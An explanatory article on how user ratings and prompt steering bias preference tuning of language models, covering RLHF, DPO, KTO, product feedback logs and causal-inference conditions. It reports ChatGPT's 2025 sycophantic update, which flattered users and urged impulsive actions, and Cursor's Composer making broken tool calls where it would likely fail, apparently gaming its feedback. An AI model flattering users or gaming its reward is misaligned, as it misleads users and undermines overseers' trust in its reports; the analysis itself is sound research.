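# Preference learning when users both steer and rate a model's answers

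## What does a model learn from when users both prompt it and rate it?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers use people's judgements of the model's answers to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate a smaller set of good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from comparisons between behaviours, since an explicit formula for the objective is often very hard to write. The name RLHF appeared about ten years later. Developers still use preference tuning, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary*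 (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among that model's training material.

Most of these judgements come from paid workers. Chat products also collect them from users, through thumbs-up buttons, heart reactions and side-by-side choices. A user who rates an answer has usually also written the prompt, which can bias what the model learns.

A language model defines a probability distribution over answers given a context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text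 before it. Tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes these probabilities, and so moves probability from some answers to others.

It helps to split the context into a question and steering text. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish, followed by an instruction to start each sentence with the letter g. Here the request is the question and the instruction is the steering text. The same model wrote quite different poems with and without the instruction. The division is partly a matter of choice, since one could call the whole prompt the question. It is useful when a developer cares about the poem people get when they ask only for a short poem about a goldfish.

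The following symbols recur throughout:

- x is the question.
- s is the steering text: any further text, from instructions to earlier turns of the conversation, that changes which answer is likely. It may be empty.
- y is the answer.
- f is the feedback. For a single answer it is 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and for a pair it records which answer won.
- b(y|x,s) is the logging policy, the probabilities with which the deployed model produced the answers on record. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the actions here are answers.
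- π(y|x) is the target policy, the model that the developer wants to evaluate or improve, on questions without steering text.

### From a prompt to a weight update

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete route from user to model in the Meta AI chatbot. Suppose someone a few turns into a chat asks for a birthday message for a sister. The request is x, and the earlier turns are s. The deployed model samples a message y from b(y|x,s). The user likes the message, presses and holds on it, and picks a heart, so f = 1.

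That event becomes a row in the feedback log, the stored record of contexts, answers and ratings that developers use for tuning. Each of Meta's rows contains up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt, the answer and the label. An answer without a heart gets the label 0, whether the user disliked it or never thought about the button. The second case must be far more common, because only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart.

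Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples from such rows and raised the share of hearts to 10%. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to predict whether an answer would get a heart. This is a reward model, which takes a context and an answer and returns a score. Because the training set has a higher share of hearts than the real data, the model's raw scores are far above the real rate of hearts, but they can still be used to rank answers.

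In the last step, the chatbot itself, a larger model, wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure updated the chatbot on the selected one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on paid workers' judgements, had their own prompts and a larger share of the total weight. A user's heart therefore affects the chatbot's weights only through the reward model, which scores new answers that the user has not seen, often to prompts that other people wrote. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none.

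OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to those signals.

### How ratings become a training signal

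A comparison is not yet a number that a training procedure can maximise. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, presents as the backbone of reward modelling. It gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x,s) = σ(r(x,s,y₁) − r(x,s,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

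An answer's chance of winning rises with its lead in score over the other answer, and depends only on that lead. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to every answer's score in one context doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons within contexts cannot show whether the answers in one context are better than those in another.

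To fit a reward model to comparisons, the developer minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x,s,y_w) − r(x,s,y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. This raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. With single ratings the developer can instead fit an ordinary classifier, as Han and colleagues did, which raises the scores of answers with hearts and lowers the rest.

Training a language model for nothing but a high score tends to go wrong, because the score is reliable only for answers resembling those that people rated. RLHF therefore maximises

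average of r(x,s,y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the model in training, which also supplies the answers in the average, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the same model before tuning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers drawn from π_θ, and it measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

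This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x,s) = π_ref(y|x,s) · e^(r(x,s,y)/β) / Z(x,s),

in which Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% and answer B 80%, and that A scores 1 and B scores 0. With β = 5 the best policy gives A about 23%, and with β = 0.5 about 65%. An answer that the reference model could never produce stays at zero whatever its score. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that in 2026 many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents leave the penalty out. Their rewards come largely from automatic checks, which are harder to exploit than a learned model of human taste. Feedback from users does not have that protection.

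Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. They solve the last equation for r and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z depends only on the context, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Write ρ(y) for log[π_θ(y|x,s)/π_ref(y|x,s)], the amount by which tuning has raised an answer's log-probability. The DPO loss for one comparison is

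−log σ(β[ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)]).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with larger steps when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the loss also falls when both probabilities drop and the loser's drops faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody rated. Several open models of late 2025, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, used DPO or a mixture that contains it, though Lambert considers it a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

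DPO needs two answers to the same context. A thumbs-up button supplies one answer and one verdict, and for such data Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The loss is

λ_D(1 − σ(β[ρ(y) − z₀])) for an answer rated good, and

λ_U(1 − σ(β[z₀ − ρ(y)])) for an answer rated bad.

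KTO pushes ρ above the reference point z₀ for good answers and below it for bad ones. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the model and its reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it with little compute by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The two λ values balance good and bad ratings when one kind is much rarer. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion weights, and on one 7-billion-weight model it still beat DPO after the experimenters discarded 90% of the good examples. Like DPO, it can lower the probability of good and bad answers alike if the learning rate is too high. Answers whose ρ is already far from z₀ in either direction have almost no effect on training. This protects the model from some mislabelled examples, but it also means the model learns little from some correct ones that are hard to learn.

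None of these losses corrects for b(y|x,s). A row counts the same whether its answer was the model's usual response or a rare one that a particular context brought out. In DPO, the reference model may be the model that produced the log, but it anchors training and does not reweight the rows.

### Who writes the prompt and who rates the answer

In the older arrangement, the people who prompt the model and the people who rate its answers are different. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this arrangement to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI took prompts mainly from customers of its test interface, removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 per user. About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, wrote some more prompts and ranked between four and nine sampled answers to a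 prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. Customers could put any amount of steering text into their prompts, but only the contractors, who had not written those prompts, ranked the answers.

Because the contractors were rating answers to prompts that customers had written, they had to guess what the customer meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong. The contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

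A user who rates a birthday message for their sister knows her, so they don't have to guess whether it suits her. Han and colleagues argue more broadly for user ratings because paid experts who follow guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. But the same person then supplies the question, the steering text and the rating, and decides whether to rate at all. The only part the user doesn't control is the random draw of the answer, and they can ask for another draw.

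Sometimes users shape the conversation and other people judge it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), contractors on a project named Lily review real ChatGPT conversations. Whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers is an open question. Lambert credits the question to the researcher John Schulman and says the worry behind it is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. Separating the roles is impractical in a live conversation, because someone else would have to pick the better answer before the conversation could continue.

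### Four levers

A user has four ways to affect which answers end up in the log with a rating.

Users steer the model most directly through the wording of the context. Instructions, stated opinions, roles for the model to play and pasted examples all become part of s and change b(y|x,s). A style of answer that appears once in a thousand draws for the bare question can become the normal response when the user asks for it.

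When a user regenerates an answer, the model samples again from the same context. If a certain kind of answer has probability p, a user willing to look at k samples will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and five samples, that is about 41%. A log that keeps only the last of the five answers has no record of the other four.

Users also choose which answers to rate. An answer's rating propensity, the probability that it is rated once shown, varies widely. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. The interface also affects whether users rate. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with the online marketplace eBay, reports that current feedback tools are often hard to find and unclearly worded.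 The users who do rate are presumably those who found the tools and thought a rating was worth giving.

Finally, the user decides how the conversation continues. Each turn becomes part of the context s for the next, so by the tenth message the user has written much of s and prompted the rest. Lambert notes that when a product asks the user to choose between two answers mid-conversation, the conversation normally continues from the chosen one. The user's choice then both rates an answer and steers the next one, because the chosen answer becomes part of the context.

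### What the developer wants to know and what the log contains

The developer's question is usually how ordinary users would rate the model's answers to ordinary questions. In symbols it is the value of the target policy,

V(π) = average of f over questions x, with y drawn from π(y|x),

where the average covers all the users who might ask x, whether or not they would have bothered to rate. The log contains rows (x, s, y, f). Their questions came with whatever steering text users had added, their answers came from b(y|x,s), and their ratings came from the people who chose to give one.

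Machine-learning researchers describe part of this gap by calling data on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from another model or an older version. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the same family of models, and that such data make tuning work better. By the strict definition, a feedback log becomes off-policy at the first weight update. Steering creates a further gap that neither usage captures, because it changes the model's answers without changing its weights. The same model has one distribution over poems for a user who asks for a poem about a goldfish and another for a user who also asks for the letter g. If the second user presses thumbs-up, the log gains a rating for a poem that the first user would almost never have seen.

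## Where do users have this control, and do they use it?

Most chat products, including ChatGPT, give the users who rate answers all four kinds of control. Developers rarely publish how much these ratings count in training, but OpenAI gave a fairly full account in 2025, after an update went wrong.

### Thumbs in chat products

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Its training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. That Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

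According to OpenAI's later explanation, the GPT-4o update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The episode is good evidence that changing the balance of reward signals can make a widely used model sycophantic. But neither account discusses what users had typed before they rated the answers, so it's unclear whether users had steered the model towards flattery and then rewarded it. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the ratings of flattering answers that users had asked for with the ratings of unprompted ones.

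OpenAI's tests hadn't caught the sycophancy either. The company had tried the new version on a small number of users, and the results were good on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Since thumbs ratings were part of both the training signal and the test, any liking for flattery among the raters would have raised the score in both.

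Developers still use this kind of data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that users who have opted out can still send ratings. In April 2026 GitHub began training AI models on individual users' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts enterprise customers. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (2026) lists feedback among the data, along with prompts, outputs and file names, and reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised the share of suggestions that users accepted.

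By default, Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations, but if a customer presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. The consumer version of the page, which has the same title, describes the same treatment of feedback. The stored record includes any custom styles and conversation preferences, so much of the steering text reaches the log. Anthropic detaches the user's ID before it uses the feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but presumably makes it harder to see that many ratings came from one person with particular habits.

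*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in production whose users can rate answers when they like, reports that users often ignored a clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. As a result, a model trained to predict thumbs favoured long answers over questions. As with Meta's hearts, the thumbs-ups clustered at the ends of conversations. The ratio of good to bad ratings differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could do well by recognising the task. Reward models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns, which are part of s. The developers decided against training directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores for ranking several candidate answers to the same prompt.

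Han and colleagues were more confident in the hearts on Meta's chatbot. Across ten past updates, the rate of hearts their reward model predicted correlated at 0.95 with the rate users gave. This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but weaker evidence that hearts indicate good answers. Han and colleagues warn that the heart score, used alone, would overweight a positive tone.

### Coding tools that retrain within hours

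Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, trains on its users' behaviour much faster. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and runs whenever they type a character or move the cursor, which comes to over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in a simplified form: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

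0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the best policy shows it only when p is above 25%.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a method that estimates which change in the weights would raise the average reward:

gradient of average reward = average of f · ∇log π_θ(y|x,s), with y drawn from π_θ(y|x,s).

Here f is the reward, and ∇log π_θ is the direction to move the weights to make the suggestion more likely. Accepted suggestions push the weights in that direction, and rejected ones push them the opposite way. The equation requires suggestions from the current model, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users and collects fresh data from it, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about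 as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Users of Cursor's Tab write the context themselves, because it is their code. They can type a few more characters until the right suggestion appears and then accept it. This is mostly harmless, because Cursor wants good suggestions in the files that programmers actually have open, and those are the contexts in the log.

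Composer, Cursor's agent for larger coding tasks, is closer to a chatbot, since users describe the task in words and reply to the result. In March 2026, Cursor reported that it could release an improved Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and checks for regressions before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

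The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy in the strict sense, but users still steer the model. A message such as "no, use the existing function" both expresses dissatisfaction and instructs the agent, so the user can hardly give that feedback without steering the next answer. The model's behaviour can also affect what counts as feedback, as Cursor found when Composer began to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

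### Follow-up messages and edits

Chat users give a lot of feedback in their messages, without using rating buttons. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of messages were praise. Another 26.51% retried an earlier request with a correction or clarification, and 4.77% repeated a request with nothing added. Excluding opening messages, about 43% of messages retried an earlier request. After the fifth turn, attempts with a correction made up 83% of messages. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-4o assigned the labels, but users plainly often steer the model to get a better answer.

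Jin and colleagues turned the corrections into training data. A model rewrites its earlier answer in response to the user's complaint, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, given the conversation and a short summary of that user's preferences. The model thus learns to give the answer the user wanted without first being corrected. In a companion method, a reward model ranks 64 new answers by how well they suit the same summary.

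Jin and colleagues ran their experiments on WildChat conversations rather than logs from Meta's own products. To avoid training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, they kept only the user messages and had a Llama model with 8 billion weights write new answers. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer therefore became feedback on a Llama answer that the user had never seen. The researchers discarded rewrites that scored below the original, which should remove some of the mismatches.

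With edits, the user writes the preferred answer outright. Suppose a writing assistant drafts an email and its user fixes the draft before sending it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, treat the edited text as preferred to the draft. Only the draft came from the model, so b(y|x,s) does not describe how the winning answer got into the log. Misra and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about users:

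q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π_opt(y′|x) / π_opt(y|x),

where q(y′|x,y) is the probability that a user edits y into y′, and x stands here for the whole context. In words, if the best policy is three times as likely to write y′ as y, users are three times as likely to edit y into y′ as the reverse. The Bradley-Terry model then follows. The experiments used simulated users, so it remains open how closely real editing fits the assumption.

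### How public datasets were collected

Many researchers have no product logs and work with public datasets. Raters had similar control over several of the best known.

Paid workers produced the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset for Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the protocol. A worker writes a message, sees two answers, chooses "one with which to proceed" and writes the next message, and the cycle repeats. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and used them to train reward models and then chat models.

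Workers' choices between answers also steered the rest of the conversation. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the better answer and the conversations tended to improve. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the worse one, so the conversations deteriorated. Bai and colleagues believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue conversations with the better answer. When the researchers vetted workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, having conjectured that people who drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge its answers well. But workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

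*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for image generators, links sampling to rating even more closely. In its web application, users write a prompt, see two images and pick one or declare a tie. The chosen image stays on screen and a new one replaces the loser, until the user changes the prompt. An image chosen ten times in a row therefore enters the data as the winner of ten comparisons. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgements on 66,798 prompts, or about 14.5 per prompt. Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency, to keep the scoring model from overfitting to a few prompts, but within a prompt, a repeatedly chosen image still supplies many of the wins.

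Pick-a-Pic also gives some support to letting the prompt's author do the rating. Expert annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, tried to predict which image the user had chosen. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for the trained scoring model. Kirstain and colleagues point out that the annotators didn't know what the user had in mind. The dataset is still in use. *FestDPO* (2026) tunes image generators on a version with 851,293 pairs, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses its anonymised user IDs to learn the individual tastes of 631 frequent users.

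Users control only part of the sampling on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Undecided visitors can keep chatting before they vote. The platform draws the two models, and it changes each model's odds of being drawn as models are added and retired, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million.

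Chiang and colleagues correct for those odds. Their estimate of how often one model in a pair a beats the other is

(1/T) · Σ H_t · 1{A_t = a} / P_t(a),

where T is the number of votes, A_t is the pair in vote t, H_t records which model won, and P_t(a) is the probability with which the platform drew that pair. The indicator 1{A_t = a} is 1 for votes on pair a and 0 for all others. If the platform shows a pair in one vote out of 50, each vote on it counts 50 times. The estimate is unbiased, because the platform set P_t(a) itself and knows it exactly. No such number exists for the prompts. The resulting leaderboard therefore ranks models on the questions that Arena visitors choose to ask, worded as they choose to word them.

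The control that raters have in each system, and the use of their ratings, compare as follows:

| System | Wording of the context | Another draw | Choice of what to rate | Continuation | Use of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs | Free | On request | Free | Free | One reward signal among several |
| Cursor Tab | The user's own code | By typing further | Very little | Accepted code joins the context | Direct training of Tab |
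| Cursor Composer | Free | By asking again | Some, since ordinary behaviour also counts | Free | Direct training of Composer |
| HH-RLHF | Free, within the task | None in the protocol | Little | From the chosen answer | Reward models, then chat models |
| Pick-a-Pic | Free | After every choice | The user can stop at any time | The chosen image stays | A scoring model, later image generators |
| Chatbot Arena | Free | By starting again with new models | The visitor can leave without voting | Free until the vote | A leaderboard and a public dataset |

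### Do people rate to influence what they see later?

The users described so far mostly want a better answer now. A user may also rate an item to change what a system shows them later. The rating then no longer measures how much they liked the item.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever the participant did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

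The experimenters told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

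People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as people who believed that listening time mattered, according to the paper's abstract. The averages in the results, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, give a ratio closer to 1.8. Much of the gap arose because the second group held back, rating 3.0 fewer songs than participants who had no information, while the first group rated 2.9 more. The promise of personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes on average, and participants who received it also skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

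Participants might have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and that the group told about listening time cut back on likes, which its instructions never mentioned. This reply is fairly convincing, but one result fits less well with the idea that people were rating to get better recommendations. If they were, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. The experiment found no clear sign of that, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that people already believe likes are what counts when they enter the experiment.

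In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described such behaviour on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the free-text replies, and its counts varied a lot between runs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up anyway, hoping to get similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want their feed to fill with similar ones.

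In an earlier theoretical paper, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show that strategic users can help a platform at first, because their exaggerated signals are easier to read. But the data depend on the algorithm the platform was running when it collected them, so they don't reliably predict how the same people would behave under another one.

None of this shows how people rate chatbots. The participants were told what the algorithm would respond to, which chatbot users seldom are. The experiment also held the songs fixed, so it measured changes in rating and listening but didn't test anything like changing an answer through the prompt. Users' motives differ too, because a like on a music service affects one's own recommendations, often soon, whereas a thumbs-up on ChatGPT feeds into a model that 500 million people a week shared in April 2025.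 One rating is unlikely to noticeably change the answers the rater gets. The comparison with music would be closer for a chatbot that adapts to each user's ratings. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was building a way for users to influence their own interactions directly through real-time feedback.

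## What bias does it put into the learned preferences?

A rating in a feedback log records how one person liked the answer they received. To learn whether the answer suits people in general, a developer also needs to know how everyone else would have rated it, including those who received a different answer. Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 for experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to other data. For each user i who asks question x, let F_i(y) be the rating the user would give answer y. This rating is defined for every answer the model could write, but the log can only contain ratings of answers the user saw.

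An answer's true approval rate is the average of F_i(y) over all the users who ask x. The developer could measure it by showing y to a random sample of those users. The log instead contains the ratings of people who happened to see y or arranged to see it. If a learner takes those ratings at face value, then

bias(y) = average of F_i(y) over users who saw y − average of F_i(y) over all users who ask x.

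Assume for the moment that users rate whatever they see, since their freedom not to is a separate problem.

The same gap appears in medicine. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) describe a case where doctors give heart transplants mostly to the sickest patients, so recipients may die more often than other patients even if transplants save lives. With chatbots, the error usually makes an answer look better rather than worse, because the people who steer the model towards an answer tend to be the ones who will like it.

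### Three conditions for trusting a log

Hernán and Robins list three conditions under which data from outside an experiment can stand in for a randomised one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply them to preference tuning. For single ratings they are:

- **Consistency.** The rating in the log is the user's potential rating of the answer they saw, so f = F_i(y).
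- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among users with the same recorded context, those who saw y would on average rate it the same as those who didn't. A confounder is a trait of the user that affects both which answers the model samples and how the user rates them. The condition fails if the log lacks such a trait.
- **Overlap.** Every answer of interest has a probability above zero in every context of interest. Statisticians also call this positivity.

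Together they allow two substitutions:

average of f over users who saw y in context (x,s)

= average of F_i(y) over users who saw y in context (x,s), by consistency,

= average of F_i(y) over all users in context (x,s), by no unmeasured confounding.

Overlap ensures that the first line has rows to average. A randomised experiment meets all three conditions by design, but someone working from a log has to assume them, and Hernán and Robins call these assumptions "often heroic". Overlap can sometimes be checked by counting, but the absence of unmeasured confounding cannot, because it concerns ratings that people would have given to answers they never saw.

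Consistency requires "answer y" to mean one definite thing. A natural experiment on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, shows how this requirement can fail. From March 2026, when a model had already answered a visitor's opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or showed the stored answer all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared votes on 265 texts that the site had shown both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once, and in the second case voters more often called it superficial or incorrect. A product that stores answers to common questions but generates fresh ones for unusual prompts would therefore probably record lower ratings for plain questions than for steered ones, even if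 the answers were equally good.

Steering text creates a more basic version of this problem. A poem in which every sentence starts with g is odd unless the user asked for it, in which case it is a success. The rating applies to the poem as an answer to a particular context, so a learner that attributes the rating to the poem alone combines two different treatments, the poem with the request and the poem without it.

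### How self-written prompts confound the ratings

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give medical expertise as an example of a confounder, because it affects both the prompts a user writes and the answers the user prefers. Doctors may ask about a drug in technical language, get technical answers and rate them highly. A model trained on those ratings may learn that technical answers to medical questions are good, although a worried parent asking about the same drug might not understand them. This can happen because users write their own prompts, so their profession can influence which prompts and answers they rate. Assigning prompts at random would remove that influence.

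Real conversations provide some evidence of this. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena. From each they took 1,000 prompts whose answers users went on to praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints, and 1,000 at random. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the Arena data they were also the lowest in quality, and many came from people trying to jailbreak the model (get it past its safety rules), who praised it to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, however, praise followed the best prompts. The evidence is rough because the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise and complaints, and in fully annotated conversations it sorted only 55% of messages correctly into praise, complaint and neither. But the jailbreakers' aim clearly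 determined both what they asked for and what they approved of.

The random draw of each answer partly protects against confounding. Two doctors who send the same context may get different answers by chance, so comparing their ratings is fair. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that ordinary chatbot use in this sense continually produces tiny randomised experiments. A developer who recorded everything the model received, kept every draw and compared answers only within identical contexts would have no unmeasured confounding.

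Those requirements are hard to meet because the log may omit some of what the model received. For example, a chatbot may remember a user's profession from earlier conversations when the log contains only the current one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem. The policy that produced the data may have acted on information that the learner doesn't have, while the new policy must choose from the recorded context alone.

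Practically every query to a chatbot is also unique once its history is included, as Athey and colleagues note, so a learner has to group different contexts together and may group the wrong ones. In their example, people who ask for help with homework get answers with more facts and use the chatbot more than people who ask about relationships. When the two groups are pooled, answers with more facts are associated with heavier use, even though adding facts to advice about a break-up might put people off.

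Even a perfectly fair comparison among doctors doesn't show what parents prefer. To learn that, the developer needs ratings that parents gave to technical answers, and the log may contain few of them because parents seldom ask for such answers. When users write their own prompts, the probabilities can all be above zero, as overlap requires, and still be too small to be useful. *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, distinguishes overlap from a stricter version, in which every probability stays at least some fixed distance from zero and one. Estimates often need the stricter version to limit their variance. In a thousand conversations, an answer with probability 0.02 appears about 20 times, while an answer with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing.

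### A worked example

Suppose a model can give two kinds of answer to a question, A and B. When the user doesn't steer it, the model gives A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. Ordinary users approve of A 70% of the time and of B 40% of the time, so the developer should want the model to keep preferring A.

The log contains 1,000 ordinary conversations and 100 steered ones. In the steered conversations, users add text that makes B appear half the time. They always approve of B and never of A. The expected counts are:

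| Conversations | A shown | A approved | B shown | B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 980 | 686 (70%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 steered | 50 | 0 (0%) | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| All 1,100 | 1,030 | 686 (67%) | 70 | 58 (83%) |

In the pooled data, B's approval rate is 58/70 = 0.83 and A's is 686/1030 = 0.67, so the order has reversed. This assumes that the learner ignores the steering text and so pools the two contexts. A learner that kept them apart would find the right rates for the plain question in the top row, although B's rate would rest on just 20 ratings and have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. We would need experiments to find out how far a neural network keeps such contexts apart.

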